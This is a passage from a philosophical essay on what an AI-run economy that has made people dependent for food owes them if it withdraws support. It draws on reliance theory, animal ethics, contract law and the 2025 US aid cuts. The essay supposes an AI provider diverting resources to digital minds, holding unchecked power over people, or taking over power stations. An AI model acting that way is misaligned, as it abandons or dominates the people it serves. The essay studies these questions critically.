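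It may be unclear which systems can speak for the economy. A customer-service system might tell a worried farmer that he will always have food, though nobody designed it to make promises. P. S. Atiyah held that people are bound if others can reasonably take their conduct as a promise. Owens disagrees, using an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes through a marriage ceremony believing that it is a rehearsal and that the bride is only standing in for the woman he loves. Surely he may still marry the woman he loves the next day. But the groom was not careless, whereas an economy that lets its systems reassure millions of people can check what those systems say. Even if Owens is right that nobody can promise by accident, Principle D would still apply.

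The fifth condition, mutual knowledge, raises a similar difficulty. The farmer knows that a system has reassured him, but the system that plans deliveries may lack this information. If so, the economy as a whole arguably fails the condition. If that were enough to avoid a duty, a provider could give as much assurance as it liked and then escape the duty by keeping its customer records from its planners. A human company that organised its departments this way would get little sympathy, because it would have caused its own ignorance.

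## Inviting people to depend on you without promising anything

A provider that never promises food and never tries to reassure anyone can still do a great deal to make people depend on it. It might do so in any of these ways, from the mildest to the most forceful:

1. It offers bread on better terms than farmers can match, and leaves people to respond as they like.
2. It encourages people to drop their fallback, for instance by paying them to scrap their tractors.
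3. It closes off the alternatives, by buying the mills and shutting them or by outbidding farmers for land and water.
4. It destroys the alternatives, for instance by flooding the fields.

Destroying the farms is wrong whatever you think about dependence. Someone who burns down your house owes you compensation even if they have never given you anything. Likewise, a provider that flooded the fields would owe people a living even if it had never fed them. The other cases are harder because the provider only sells, advises or buys.

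### Macdonald's rope

In a debate with Joseph Raz, the legal philosopher Neil MacCormick argued that people can acquire a duty just by getting someone to rely on them (*Voluntary Obligations and Normative Powers*, MacCormick and Raz, 1972).

In his main example, Jones has been swimming from a beach at the foot of a cliff and has not noticed how fast the tide is rising. If he runs at once, he may just reach the path to safety. Macdonald, who is walking along the cliff top with a climbing rope, sees him and lowers it. Jones waits for the rope, and by the time it arrives he can no longer reach the path. He starts to climb. Macdonald has promised nothing, and perhaps neither man has said a word, but it would clearly be wrong for Macdonald to let go and walk away.

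MacCormick explains this with a general principle. If you intentionally or knowingly induce someone to rely on you, and they act in a way that may seriously harm them if you let them down, you have an obligation not to let them down. He derives the principle from the duty not to cause preventable harm. Lowering the rope did Jones no harm by itself, and if Macdonald had never lowered it, Jones might have run to safety, so it was the two acts together that killed him. The complaint about the provider's conduct as a whole has the same form. Offering bread does no harm by itself, and the provider may have been free to offer none, but offering it and then stopping takes people from 40 to 5.

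A helper who withdraws support does wrong only if they knew someone was relying on it. Suppose a student applies to a university in order to work with a Dr Jekyll, who moves to another university before the student arrives. Jekyll has done nothing wrong, because he neither encouraged the student to rely on him nor knew that the student had. Whoever runs an economy that feeds a whole population could hardly claim ignorance, since orders for its food would rise as each farm closed.

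MacCormick draws support from *Inwards v. Baker*, an English case of 1965. In 1931 a young man wanted to build a bungalow but could not afford a site, so his father suggested building it on the father's land. The son did so and went on living there after his father died in 1951. In 1963 the trustees of the father's will sued to get him out, and they lost. The father had never transferred the land to his son, but he had encouraged him to spend money in the belief that he could stay. The trustees had not encouraged the son themselves, yet they had to respect the arrangement because they had inherited the land. By the same reasoning, an AI system that took over the provider's power stations would also take over the provider's duties to people who had arranged their lives around the supply.

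MacCormick also thinks Macdonald must hold on even if he could save two other people by leaving. If he is right, a provider may not drop people just because digital minds would gain somewhat more. But his reason is weak. He says the harm to the others is not a morally significant consequence of Macdonald's conduct, because Macdonald did not know about them when he lowered the rope. Suppose Macdonald had seen everyone in danger from the start and chosen Jones. Once Jones had missed his chance to run, Macdonald would surely still have to hold on. Likewise, a provider that always knew it would want the energy for digital minds cannot be freer to leave than one that found out later. A better reason for holding on is that Jones lost his way out because of the rope, while the others were no worse off for it.

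### Advice with a disclaimer

In his reply, Raz imagines that John wants to know whether he can rely on Harry for a lift to town. Harry says that he will almost certainly offer one, and that John would be wiser to rely on him than to make other arrangements, but that this is advice and not a promise. Harry deliberately induces John to rely on him without promising anything.

People can also make promises without trying to induce reliance. Colin promises David a million pounds on his 21st birthday but begs him to live as if he had never heard of it, since expecting the money might ruin his character. Colin still owes David the money. Raz concludes that MacCormick has described a different kind of duty. People make promises to bind themselves and give someone else a right, while the duty in *Inwards v. Baker* arises whether or not anyone wanted it.

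Suppose Harry decides to stay at home after the last bus has gone. John has no right to the lift, but he can fairly complain if Harry could have telephoned while the buses were still running. Harry also has more control over the outcome than an ordinary adviser does. A weather forecaster who tells people to leave their umbrellas at home can't control the rain, but Harry decides whether his own advice turns out well.

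A provider could speak to farmers as Harry speaks to John, telling them that they would be wiser to sell their tractors, that it will almost certainly keep supplying them, and that it promises nothing. The disclaimer would defeat a claim to bread at 100. It would do much less to excuse leaving them at 5, because the provider advised them to sell and then made that advice bad by withdrawing its support.

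### Kant's walks

Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk in Königsberg so punctually that people could set their watches by him. Suppose he goes on walking, knowing that a neighbour relies on him in this way. Surely he may stay in bed tomorrow, yet MacCormick's principle, read literally, seems to oblige him to keep up his walks.

The legal theorist Stephen Perry uses the example of Kant's walks to support a narrower test, which Gergen (2006) adopts in *The Ambit of Negligence Liability for Pure Economic Loss*. Kant has a duty only if he knows, or should know, that the neighbour could reasonably infer from his conduct that he intends the neighbour to feel able to rely on him. Telling the neighbour that he could set his watch by the walks would be enough. Perry argues that such an invitation changes what the other person chooses to do, so someone who makes it carelessly interferes with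 that person's control over their own life.

Merely offering better terms usually fails Perry's test, because a customer who buys cheap bread has no particular reason to think the seller wants him to scrap his tractor. A payment for scrapping tractors passes easily. Publishing delivery schedules for the next 20 years would probably pass too, because it is hard to see what else they would be for. Even then the duty would be limited. Gergen (2011), in *Negligent Misrepresentation as Contract*, points out that someone who invites reliance on a statement owes reasonable care but does not commit himself, as a promiser does, to bringing anything about.

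Perry designed the test for people who lose only money. Courts ask for less when someone could suffer physical injury. Gergen illustrates this with a father called Vigil, who stands at a street corner every morning to see his own child safely across. Other parents notice and start letting their children walk to school alone. Vigil never invited them to do so, and nobody would think he stands there for their benefit. But if he knows they are doing this, he must tell them before he leaves the corner unattended.

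Hunger is a physical harm, so a provider that only sells bread is in Vigil's position rather than Kant's. Farmers who are going to starve would not need to show that the provider invited them to rely on it, though farmers whose land has lost value might. Vigil can meet his duty with one day's notice because the other parents can still walk to school, but people who no longer have farms need far longer.

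Farms might also close in an AI economy without anyone appearing to invite people to depend on it. In September 2008 a Google program misdated an old article about the 2002 bankruptcy of United Airlines. On 8 September, an employee of a research firm passed a summary to the news service Bloomberg without reading the article, and Bloomberg reported the bankruptcy as news. Automatic trading systems began to sell, and the share price fell from $12.30 to about $3 in 37 minutes. Gergen thinks the people who lost money had no claim, because none of these firms appeared to be inviting traders to act on the report. He accepts that this body of law is poorly suited to losses that machines jointly produce, and he would leave room for special rules to protect especially vulnerable people from clearly unreasonable conduct. People with no other source of food are good candidates for such protection.

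### Does vulnerability alone create the duty?

In *Vulnerabilities and Responsibilities* (Goodin, 1985), Robert Goodin argues that our special responsibilities to families, friends and clients come from their vulnerability to us, not from anything we agreed to, so we need not look for an invitation to depend on us. The central claim of his book *Protecting the Vulnerable*, published the same year, is that we must protect other people's interests to the extent that they depend on our choices and actions (quoted in *The Vulnerability Principle*, an essay on the book).

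Goodin explains promises in the same way. According to *Promises and Contracts*, an essay by the same writer, he thinks a promise matters mainly because the other person builds plans around it and so becomes vulnerable to betrayal. On this view, promising is one of many ways to make someone depend on you.

On this view the provider has the same duty to its customers whether it sold them bread, bought up their mills or found them starving after a drought. Goodin's principle also covers the farmer's granddaughter, who never chose to rely on anyone and is hard to protect under theories of reliance.

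The trouble is that the duty falls on whoever happens to be able to help. Goodin accepts this, and writes that your "special ability to help" imposes the duty on you. He is convincing about emergencies. If a passenger on an aeroplane stops breathing, a nurse on board has a duty to step forward that someone with no medical training does not. It is less clear that ability should settle who feeds a population for decades. Suppose a second AI economy has never sold anyone food but has just as much to spare as the provider. If vulnerability is all that matters, the newcomer owes people as much as the provider does. Yet most of us would turn first to the provider, which closed the farms.

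Vulnerability alone also doesn't give people a stronger claim than digital minds, because any digital minds that already run on the provider's energy depend on it as completely as the people do. A stronger claim has to be based on something about the past, such as the fact that the people used to have farms.

Kittay (2016), in *Two Dogmas of Moral Theory*, also objects that Goodin ignores how people came to depend on each other. In her example, a slave's master falls so ill that he will die without the slave's care. Goodin's principle gives the slave a duty to stay, even if this is the only chance to escape. Goodin replies that the slave's own interests are also vulnerable to the slave's choices, and may come first. Kittay finds this reply inadequate because the parent of a helpless child cannot put their own interests first so easily, although the child needs them no more than the sick master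 needs the slave. She thinks the difference must be that slavery is unjust, and that the injustice cancels the duty.

Her objection could help some providers. The case so far has assumed an AI economy that offered its services voluntarily. If people had instead built minds that could suffer, forced them to grow food and then come to depend on them, the minds would be in the slave's position, and the people's dependence would give them no claim on the minds. A child who had forced nobody would still have a claim, but would have to make it against someone else or on grounds of simple humanity.

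### Animals people have made dependent

Philosophers have thought most carefully about induced dependence in the case of domesticated animals. In *Doing Right by Our Animal Companions*, Burgess-Jackson (1998) argues that anyone who takes an animal into their home acquires a responsibility to provide for its needs, mainly because doing so closes off the other ways it might have met them. A dog in a locked flat cannot hunt, scavenge or find a kinder owner.

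*Animal Ethics in Context* (Palmer, 2010) starts from two news stories. In 2007 thousands of wildebeest died while crossing the Mara River in Kenya, and the public seemed to accept it. The discovery of 114 neglected horses, hungry and infested with worms, caused outrage. Horses and wildebeest probably suffer in much the same way, so the animals' capacities cannot explain the difference. Palmer argues that people made the horses dependent and therefore have a duty to care for them, whereas the wildebeest were living their own lives.

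*Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals* (Palmer, 2015) adds that the duty is strongest when people create the dependence deliberately. Climate change may also leave animals needing help, but its effects are less intended and harder to predict than those of selective breeding, so any duty to assist is probably weaker. A provider that bought the mills to gain customers resembles a breeder. One that sold cheap bread and regretted seeing the farms close is closer to a polluter, although farm closures are far easier to predict than the effect of a car journey on a caribou herd.

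Palmer admits that it can be hard to say who has the duty generations later. If someone abandons a cat and its descendants run wild, nobody in particular seems responsible when one of them falls ill. The same problem would arise if the systems that closed the farms had vanished, but an economy, unlike a cat owner, can outlast generations of those who depend on it.

A breeder who leaves a litter of puppies by the roadside treats them very badly, even if the breeder never intended or agreed to look after them. This counts against a rival explanation, that owners have duties to their pets because they accepted those duties by bringing the animals home. On that explanation, a provider that never accepted any responsibility has none.

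Will Kymlicka and Sue Donaldson think care is not enough. They set out their view in *Zoopolis* (2011) and develop it in *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship* (2014), where they discuss two oxen, Bill and Lou. The oxen had ploughed the fields of Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years when Lou injured a leg and Bill would not work with a new partner. The college decided to turn them into hamburgers. A sanctuary offered to take them for free, but the college refused, because living oxen would go on consuming resources and emitting greenhouse gases while no longer replacing a tractor.

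The college's reasoning is uncomfortably similar to the provider's, since both want to stop spending resources on dependents when those resources could do more good elsewhere. Refusing to let the sanctuary help makes the college's conduct worse, because the college is then preventing anyone else from taking over as well as ending its own support.

Kymlicka and Donaldson argue that people brought domesticated animals into human society, bred them to depend on human care and closed off any immediate prospect of an independent life. They compare this to how some human societies brought in slaves and indentured labourers as a lower caste. Justice required making freed slaves and their descendants full members of the society they were already in, not sending them back to Africa. For animals, membership would include a right to stay, health care, provision for retirement and some weight in decisions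 about the common good.

If people who depend on an AI economy are members of it, they have a claim to food and to a say in how the economy uses its energy. The provider also could not meet its duty by forcing them back to farming, since Kymlicka and Donaldson oppose forcing domesticated cattle to live wild again. Membership would presumably extend to digital minds too, so it would give people a secure place but not necessarily the 100 units they were used to.

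The comparison with animals does not hold for adults who could have refused, because wolves never chose to become dogs. Breeders also changed the bodies and temperaments of dogs over many generations, whereas a farmer who gives up farming remains as capable as anyone else of learning it again. People, unlike dogs, can understand a warning. Telling farmers a year ahead that their support will end gives them a chance to store seed, and they can form a government that makes everyone contribute to a reserve.

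In one respect the farmers have a stronger complaint than a pug would, because they were living at 40 before the provider came, while a pug never had a life in the wild to lose. Their small children are more like the pug, since neither can plan for the end of support and neither agreed to it.

### Which kinds of conduct create a duty?

| Basis of the duty | Better terms | Encouragement | Closing alternatives | Destruction |
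|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowingly inducing reliance (MacCormick) | Yes, if the provider knows people are giving up farms because they expect the supply to last | Yes | Only to people who relied on the supply | Only to people who relied on the supply |
| Appearing to invite reliance (Perry) | Rarely | Yes | Not by itself | Not by itself |
| Vulnerability (Goodin) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deliberately creating dependence (Palmer) | Weak or none, if the dependence is a side effect | Yes | Yes | Yes |

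Oddly, theories about reliance become less useful as the provider's conduct gets worse. A suspicious farmer who never trusted the provider, and whose farm failed because the provider bought and shut the only mill, cannot complain that it disappointed him. Judges in the Arizona rescue cases had a similar difficulty, because they treated reliance as a choice between alternatives. The farmer has to complain instead that the provider deliberately took away his means of living without it. This is much closer to Palmer's complaint about breeders than to a complaint about theft, since the farmer does not own the mill and the miller may have been delighted with the price.

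Merely offering better terms is the most disputed case. When a supermarket opens and the village grocer closes, hardly anyone thinks the supermarket must stay forever, but its customers can drive to the next town. If it were the only source of food within reach, and its managers knew that, closing it without warning would seem much harder to defend.

### They took the better offer

Many people will feel that adults who accept a favorable offer must live with the consequences. In *Poverty, Responsibility Practices, and Social Welfare*, Meyers starts from the presumption that healthy, capable adults are responsible for meeting their own needs, and asks when that presumption fails. *Curious Incident*, an article on English negligence law, makes a similar point by contrasting passive victims with people who suffer a loss because they chose to rely on a statement in the hope of making money.

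The running example makes this objection look powerful. Suppose people know that support will last either ten years or 50, but not which. Someone who accepts it gets a lifetime total of 1,250 units if it lasts ten years and 5,050 if it lasts 50, compared with 2,400 from farming. If p is the probability of 50 years, accepting is the better bet on average when

5,050p + 1,250(1 − p) > 2,400,

which is true when p is more than about 30%. A sensible person could therefore accept while thinking that the support would probably end early. People who take a good bet and lose cannot usually demand their money back. These people could also have insured themselves by keeping a reserve for 2 units a year, and decided not to.

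Treating them as victims is also somewhat insulting, because it puts competent adults on a level with pets. If the provider had refused to sell them bread for fear of making them dependent, they would have lost decades of life at 100 and had good reason to resent its concern.

This argument works best against one person deciding alone, but no single farmer could keep the mill open or maintain a reserve. A community that knew the risks and had a working government bears some of the blame for not taxing everyone to pay for a reserve. But blaming the community is unfair to members who voted for the tax and lost.

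The bet was also fair only if both sides had the same information. A provider that already planned to leave after ten years knew that p was zero and that anyone who accepted would lose 1,150 units. Even a provider with no such plan could see much more than its customers. Everyone knows that a supply of food could end. It is far more useful to know that the last parts factory will close next spring and that nobody will be able to repair a tractor afterwards, but a single farmer has little chance of finding that out.

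Some people never had a choice. Suppose ages are spread evenly between 0 and 60 and people start to make such decisions at 18. After 30 years of support, only people over 48, a fifth of the population, were adults when the provider arrived. After 42 years, nobody was. The true share who had a choice could be higher, because some younger people may have come of age while a few farms were still open. Still, the longer the support lasts, the fewer people the objection applies to. Parents may decide a great deal for their children, including where they live and what they learn, but it is hard to believe that a parent's choice of cheaper bread could forfeit a child's claim not to starve.

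The worry about rewarding imprudence is a separate one, about what people will do if they expect a rescue. A 1999 review in the magazine Reason describes a dispute about this between Goodin and the philosopher David Schmidtz. Goodin asks what we should do, given that some people cannot or will not take responsibility for themselves, while Schmidtz asks how to make people less likely to need help in the first place. In *Against Personal Responsibility for Welfare* (2009), Goodin opposes the idea that people have no claim to help when their hardship results from their own free choices.

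Schmidtz's question raises a real problem. If people are certain that the provider would keep them at 40 anyway, nobody will pay for a reserve, and they will fall to 5 if the provider collapses.

But the same question applies to the provider. A provider that may leave whenever it likes and owes nothing has no reason to avoid closing the mills. If it owes more the harder it pushed people to depend on it, it has a reason to leave the mills alone. This incentive may do more good than customers' fear of hunger, because the provider can act on its own, while millions of customers have to organise.

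Asking how to keep people from needing help makes sense while the farms are still open. Once the farms are gone and the supply is ending, refusing help would mostly punish people who were children or unborn when there was still time to be prudent.

So the objection is serious against adults who accepted better terms from a provider that told them everything it knew. They can hardly insist on 100. It has much less force against people whom the provider misled or left with no alternative, and none against their children.

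### The power to cut people off

Suppose the provider supplies everyone at 100 for centuries and never stops, makes a threat or asks for anything. The arguments so far give nobody much reason to complain.

Republicans, in the philosophical sense, disagree. Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of this tradition, holds that people are unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it. The usual example is a slave with a kind master. The master may never hurt the slave, but the slave lives well only as long as the master remains kind, and so has good reason to keep the master happy.

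Rossi (2020), in *Pet Ownership and the Ethical Perils of Domination*, applies the idea to pets, describing domination as an unconstrained imbalance of power that lets some agents control others. Justice Everywhere's *The Ethics of Keeping Pets* makes a similar complaint. A loved pet may have an excellent life, but the essay treats it as unacceptable that people have made the animal so dependent on them, because things can go terribly wrong if they stop loving it.

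On this view, the wrong begins long before the provider withdraws its support. It grows as the farms close, and it is complete once people can no longer refuse the provider's terms. The provider does not have to intend any of this. People who depend on it for every meal will hesitate to oppose it, and some will learn to want only what it is likely to allow.

People can also be unfree in an arrangement they chose, just as someone who freely sells themselves into slavery is still a slave afterwards. The objection from choice may show that adults cannot complain about losing a bet, but not that they are free.

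Not all dependence is bad. In *Will Kymlicka on Animal Co-Citizens*, an interview with GBS Schweiz, Kymlicka says that depending on others is part of the human condition and not degrading. A republican can agree. People in cities depend on farmers for every meal, but no single farmer can starve them. The important questions are whether one agent can cut off the supply at will and whether anyone can stop it.

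People would therefore need some check on the provider's power, such as suppliers that are independent of each other, a court that could enforce their claims, or the say in its decisions that Kymlicka and Donaldson want for members. More bread or a kinder provider would not help. A reserve of working farms would, because people could then refuse bad terms. A provider could still seize the farms, but it would no longer have power over people simply because it could stop supplying them.

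Freedom of this sort doesn't have to be a luxury, because people can accept support and still keep their independence by maintaining the reserve, which takes only 2 units. Few people would refuse support and give up 60 units a year to escape a power that nobody was using.

Republicans also have a reason to want the dependence to end, but that reason is a poor excuse for a provider to leave. A master who abandons a slave in the desert gives up his power but leaves the slave with no more choices than before.

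## What is owed when support ends, and what could outweigh it

A provider that wants to stop feeding people can do so in better or worse ways, and the better ways usually demand more of it. Similarly, a master who wants to get rid of a slave in the desert could at least walk him to the nearest town first.

| What the provider does | What would make this a duty |
|---|---|
| Notice: tells people when the supply will end | It knows that people rely on the supply, even if it never invited them to |
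| Gradual end: reduces deliveries over years | It has taken charge of people who would be in immediate danger if it stopped overnight |
| Restored capacity: supplies land, seed and teaching until people can live at 40 by their own work | It led people to give up their farms, or helped to close them |
| Compensation: makes good the losses that rebuilding cannot repair | The same, or it broke a pledge for a good reason |
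| Indefinite support: keeps people at 100 | It pledged to do so |

The duty to give notice before ending support needs the least justification. In Gergen's example, the father at the street corner owes the other parents a warning simply because he knows that they rely on him. If people claim that the provider must rebuild their farms, they have to show that its conduct caused them to lose the farms. If they claim that it must keep them at 100, they need a pledge, or perhaps the kind of membership that Kymlicka and Donaldson want for domesticated animals.

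The order is not strict, since compensation might cost a provider less than rebuilding a mill. A larger duty also does not replace the smaller ones, so a provider that rebuilds the farms must still tell people when to expect the last delivery.

### Sixty days, and a duty to think first

Congress responded to plant closings like those in Youngstown with the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988, or WARN Act, which requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' warning of a plant closing or mass layoff. A company that gives no warning generally owes each worker pay and benefits for the missing days, up to 60. It may give less notice if it was still looking for money to keep the plant open, or if it could not reasonably have foreseen what forced it to close. Singer points out that the law does not make companies consider the costs a closure imposes on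 everyone else.

Two months is a fair time to look for another job in a town that has other jobs, but it is too short for people without farms to grow the three harvests they would need. A fixed notice period works only if most people need about the same time to prepare.

American administrative law can require officials to consider people's reliance before they act, which is different from requiring notice. *DHS v. Regents* (2020) concerned a programme, begun in 2012, that gave protection from deportation and permission to work to about 700,000 people who had come to the United States as children. They had enrolled in degrees, started businesses and bought homes. In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security decided to end the programme. The department argued that nobody could have relied on the programme, because it granted protection for only two years at a time and the original memo said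 it conferred no rights.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for a majority of five, replied that these might be good reasons to give reliance less weight, but that the department had to do the weighing itself before it decided. It could have considered letting people finish a degree or a course of medical treatment, for example. The Court set the decision aside, although everyone agreed that the department could end the programme.

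A provider could satisfy such a duty by writing a memo and then leave anyway. But if it has to write down what people have given up and which gentler ways of leaving it considered, it will find it harder to overlook that the last mill has closed. Judges can also enforce the duty without deciding how much bread people should get. In Youngstown, Edwards and his colleagues thought such decisions belonged to legislatures.

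### Back to 40, or still at 100?

In *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, Fuller and Perdue (1936) distinguish three aims a court might have when someone breaks a promise. The court might make the promiser return what they gained from the other person, which protects that person's restitution interest. It might put the other person back where they were before the promise, which protects their reliance interest. Or it might put them where they would have been if the promiser had kept the promise, which protects their expectation interest.

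In an example from Open Casebook's *13 Remedies*, a builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000 and expects to spend $90,000. The customer cancels after the builder has spent $60,000 and been paid nothing. If the unfinished building is worth $40,000 to the customer, the builder's restitution interest is $40,000. The reliance interest is the $60,000 already spent. The expectation interest is $70,000, because the builder would have received $100,000 after spending another $30,000 to finish the job.

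In the running example, protecting the reliance interest means restoring people to 40 units a year, and protecting the expectation interest means keeping them at 100. Restitution could also matter. If the provider got farmland cheaply by pledging food for life, it should give back the land, which people need to start farming again.

Fuller and Perdue think restitution is the strongest of these claims, because if A takes one unit from B, the difference between them grows by two. The claim of someone who has lost something by relying on a promise comes next, and the claim of someone who is only disappointed comes last. Fuller and Perdue find it odd to describe protecting an expectation as compensation, because it gives people something they never had. A provider could make the same objection to people who demand 100 forever, since they have never had next year's deliveries, even though they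 have received 100 for decades.

Courts nevertheless usually protect the expectation interest when someone breaks a business contract. Fuller and Perdue explain this largely on practical grounds, since people rely on agreements in many small ways that are hard to prove, such as turning down other offers. A doctor who charges for a missed appointment seems to be claiming a promised fee, but is also recovering the loss of another patient who could have come instead. A rule that protects expectations covers such losses without requiring proof of each one, and so encourages people to act on their agreements.

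These reasons have some force for the farmers too. Nobody knows how a village would be living if it had kept farming for another 30 years. It might have bred better wheat and reached 50. The village might also have turned down a second provider when it accepted the first. If the second provider's support would never have ended, even the reliance interest would be 100. Fuller and Perdue note that in a perfect market the two interests would be equal, because anyone who accepted one offer would give up another just as good. A provider that had no competitors can answer that people gave up only their farms.

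Outside business, it is less clear why anyone should get more than they lost. American lawyers drafting the rule on promises that people rely on discussed an uncle who promises his nephew Johnny $1,000. Relying on the promise, Johnny buys a car for $500. Samuel Williston, who was responsible for the draft, thought the uncle owed $1,000, because a promise is either binding or not. Another lawyer, Coudert, could not see why Johnny should get $500 more than he had spent. A promise of free food for life is closer to the uncle's promise than to a business deal, unless people gave up their land in exchange for the food.

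The two measures also correspond to two decisions a provider makes. Wonnell's *Expectation, Reliance, and the Two Contractual Wrongs* separates the decision to make a promise from the later decision to break it. Even when keeping a promise turns out to be so harsh that the promiser has a good excuse for breaking it, they may still be at fault for making it without conditions if they should have known this could happen. They should then make up for whatever the other person lost by relying on the promise. Bill Clinton argued this way in a 1992 debate about George H. W. Bush's broken pledge not to raise taxes, saying that Bush's mistake had been to make the pledge. Similarly, a provider with an excellent reason to stop could have an excuse for not keeping people at 100 and still owe them 40.

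### What rebuilding can and cannot settle

Suppose the provider decides to leave after 30 years, and people need three years to get their farms working again. Keeping them at 40 for their remaining 30 years would take 35 units a year for each person, or 1,050 over the whole period. Keeping them at 40 only until the farms were working would take 105 units each, plus the land, seed and teaching. Both courses would meet a duty based on reliance, because people would be at 40 throughout. The transition requires far less from the provider and also ends its power over them.

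Providing new farms would not fulfil a pledge to keep people at 100. They would be 60 units short in each of the 30 years, a total of 1,800, however well the new farms were doing. Someone who promised you a house does not keep that promise by giving you bricks and bricklaying lessons. The provider could offer the farms in exchange for a release from its pledge, and people who disliked depending on it might well agree. But it would have to ask them while they could still refuse, before the last shipment was late.

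Some people cannot get back to 40 by working. Someone who is 58 when the farms reopen, or too ill to dig, has lost the years in which they could have saved or trained a successor. The provider may owe them food for life even if everyone else can feed themselves.

The farms also have to work. A provider that hands over deeds and seed on its last day leaves people who have never farmed to bear the whole risk of a bad harvest. If it owes them a restored ability to feed themselves, it should keep some food in reserve until they have got through at least one bad year.

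### The American aid cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Donald Trump froze American foreign aid, and four days later the government ordered almost everyone working on aid projects to stop. In March it announced that it was cancelling 83% of the programmes of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which it then closed. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* reports that the American HIV programme was supporting treatment for an estimated 20.6 million people when the freeze began.

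The government exempted some life-saving work, but the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, found that many such programmes stayed shut. According to its later review (Center for Global Development, 2025), the awards USAID cancelled had supported about 2.3 million people on HIV drugs, and cuts to the World Food Programme ended food aid for 2.4 million people in Yemen. Nepal had relied on the United States for help with nutrition, community health and free treatment for tuberculosis and HIV. *Not Every Country Can Absorb a Shock* reports that the freeze disrupted several parts of the country's health system at once.

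#### The forecasts

The best-known forecast comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet*, which also credited USAID with preventing 91 million deaths in two decades, according to ABC News' *What to know about USAID* (2026). It compared 133 countries and territories from 2001 to 2021. Death rates were 15% lower in those that received the most USAID money per person than in those that received little or none, after adjusting for differences such as income, schooling and piped water. The researchers then simulated the years to 2030 twice, once with funding at its 2023 level and once with an 83% cut in 2025 and no funding afterwards. In the simulations, ending the funding led to about 14 million more deaths (uncertainty range 8.5 to 19.7 million), including 4.5 million among children under five.

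This forecast assumes that withdrawing money causes as many deaths as providing it prevented. That could be too optimistic, because a clinic that has come to depend on one donor may be worse off after losing that donor than if it had never had one. But the forecast leaves out any response by other donors and governments, and it assumes a complete end to funding. By December 2025 the Center for Global Development expected Congress to keep most of the money for health and humanitarian aid.

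*Wealth redistribution policies to mitigate the impact of development assistance defunding* compares this forecast with one that covers aid from all donors. The second forecast, from *Impact of two decades of humanitarian and development assistance* (2026), projects 9.4 million extra deaths by 2030 if recent declines continue and 22.6 million if the cuts are severe.

The Center for Global Development used a simpler method. It multiplied the amount cut by an estimate of lives saved per dollar: one life for every $3,457 of health aid and one for every $17,837 of humanitarian aid. For the financial year that ended in September 2025, this gives about 510,000 deaths measured against 2023 spending, or about a million measured against 2024 spending. These figures don't account for others replacing the lost aid, and the center says that they "remain guesswork" without better data.

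#### What happened to patients

The best evidence so far is about services, not deaths. Honermann, Grimsrud and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of the United States Foreign Aid Freeze*, analysed the American HIV programme's figures for 31,628 clinics and outreach sites. Between the summers of 2024 and 2025, the number of people on treatment fell by only 1.3%, to 20.1 million, less than many models had projected. But HIV tests fell by 18%, new diagnoses by 25%, the number of people starting preventive drugs by 33% and the number of health workers providing services directly by 24%. Luke and Konah (2026), in *Impact of PEPFAR Funding Cuts on HIV Programme Performance and Outcomes*, report that South Africa alone lost more than 8,000 of these workers.

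Some of the change may reflect missing reports, since a clinic that treated nobody looks the same in the data as one that sent in no figures. Nearly 442,000 patients had been attending sites that stopped reporting in 2025, and Honermann and colleagues could not find out what happened to them.

The number of people on treatment held up partly because half the patients had taken home six months of pills at their last visit, and more than a third had taken three to five months' worth. This gave them time, which the American government had not done. Governments also prioritized handing out drugs. But people who do not get tested this year are unlikely to start treatment next year, so the number on treatment may still fall.

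UNAIDS's *Ending AIDS starts with access* (2026) reports that fewer people are dying of AIDS-related illnesses, even though international HIV aid fell by 18% in 2025. HIV still kills about 1,600 people a day, according to Tuoi Tre News' *World HIV fight under pressure despite progress* (2026). The cuts may still have caused deaths, because the total might have fallen faster without them. The full number may never be known, because many of the people who recorded deaths lost their jobs in the cuts.

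Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and Elon Musk, who led the effort to close USAID, have both said that no deaths have been linked to the cuts. *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (Daniel, Augustine and colleagues, 2026) describes three children whose parents say the loss of American-funded care played a role in their deaths. Associated Press reporters have linked deaths in Nepal, Myanmar, Nigeria and Somalia to the cuts. The denial is hard to take seriously, although nobody can yet say whether the deaths number in the tens of thousands or the hundreds of thousands.

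People in the hypothetical case would be worse off than these patients, who had other donors, health ministries and clinics, and most of whom had months of medicine at home. After the freeze, Nigeria's lawmakers approved an extra $200 million for health, enough to cover about 40% of a fall in American health aid of perhaps $500 million. If one provider feeds everybody, nobody else has enough food to replace even that share.

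#### The arguments in court

Aid organisations sued, and their argument about reliance succeeded at first. In February 2025, in *AIDS Vaccine Advocacy Coalition v. Department of State*, the federal judge Amir Ali ordered the government to lift its blanket freeze. He found that officials had not explained why they needed to suspend everything to review it, and that they had disrupted thousands of agreements without considering how organisations relied on them. *DHS v. Regents* had also required the government to consider reliance. In March the Supreme Court, by five votes to four, left in place his order that the government pay for work organisations had already done.

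But Ali declined to restore the cancelled awards. In September the Supreme Court let the government withhold about $4 billion that Congress had approved, largely because it thought the organisations probably had no right to sue over the money. The Court did not decide whether the government had treated anyone fairly.

The results roughly match Fuller and Perdue's ranking. Organisations that had already done work for the government won, while those hoping for future funds mostly lost. Patients were not parties to the case. They had usually relied on the support far more heavily than any contractor had, but they had no agreement with the United States that a court could enforce.

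#### Was the aid ever owed?

The State Department told the Associated Press that the United States still gives more health and humanitarian aid than any other country, and that the rest of the world needs to "share the burden". This response rests on the view that aid is a gift, which the giver may stop. Many people would agree that the United States did not owe Nepal a nutrition programme in 2024. But a donor's freedom not to start a programme does not settle how it may end one. Reducing payments over several years would have respected that freedom almost as well as the stop-work order did.

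Rubio has also argued that charity left the leaders of poor countries addicted to it, but this is a poor defence of ending aid abruptly. If American aid did lead governments to neglect their own clinics, the United States helped create the danger of stopping it and has more reason to withdraw slowly, as a doctor would taper a drug that a patient had come to depend on.

It is also doubtful that the aid had this effect everywhere. Honermann and colleagues, most of whom work for the AIDS research charity amfAR, cite amfAR figures showing that government health spending and the health workforce grew nearly twice as fast in countries in the American HIV programme as elsewhere. The programme may have chosen countries that were already improving. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that aid generally replaced local effort.

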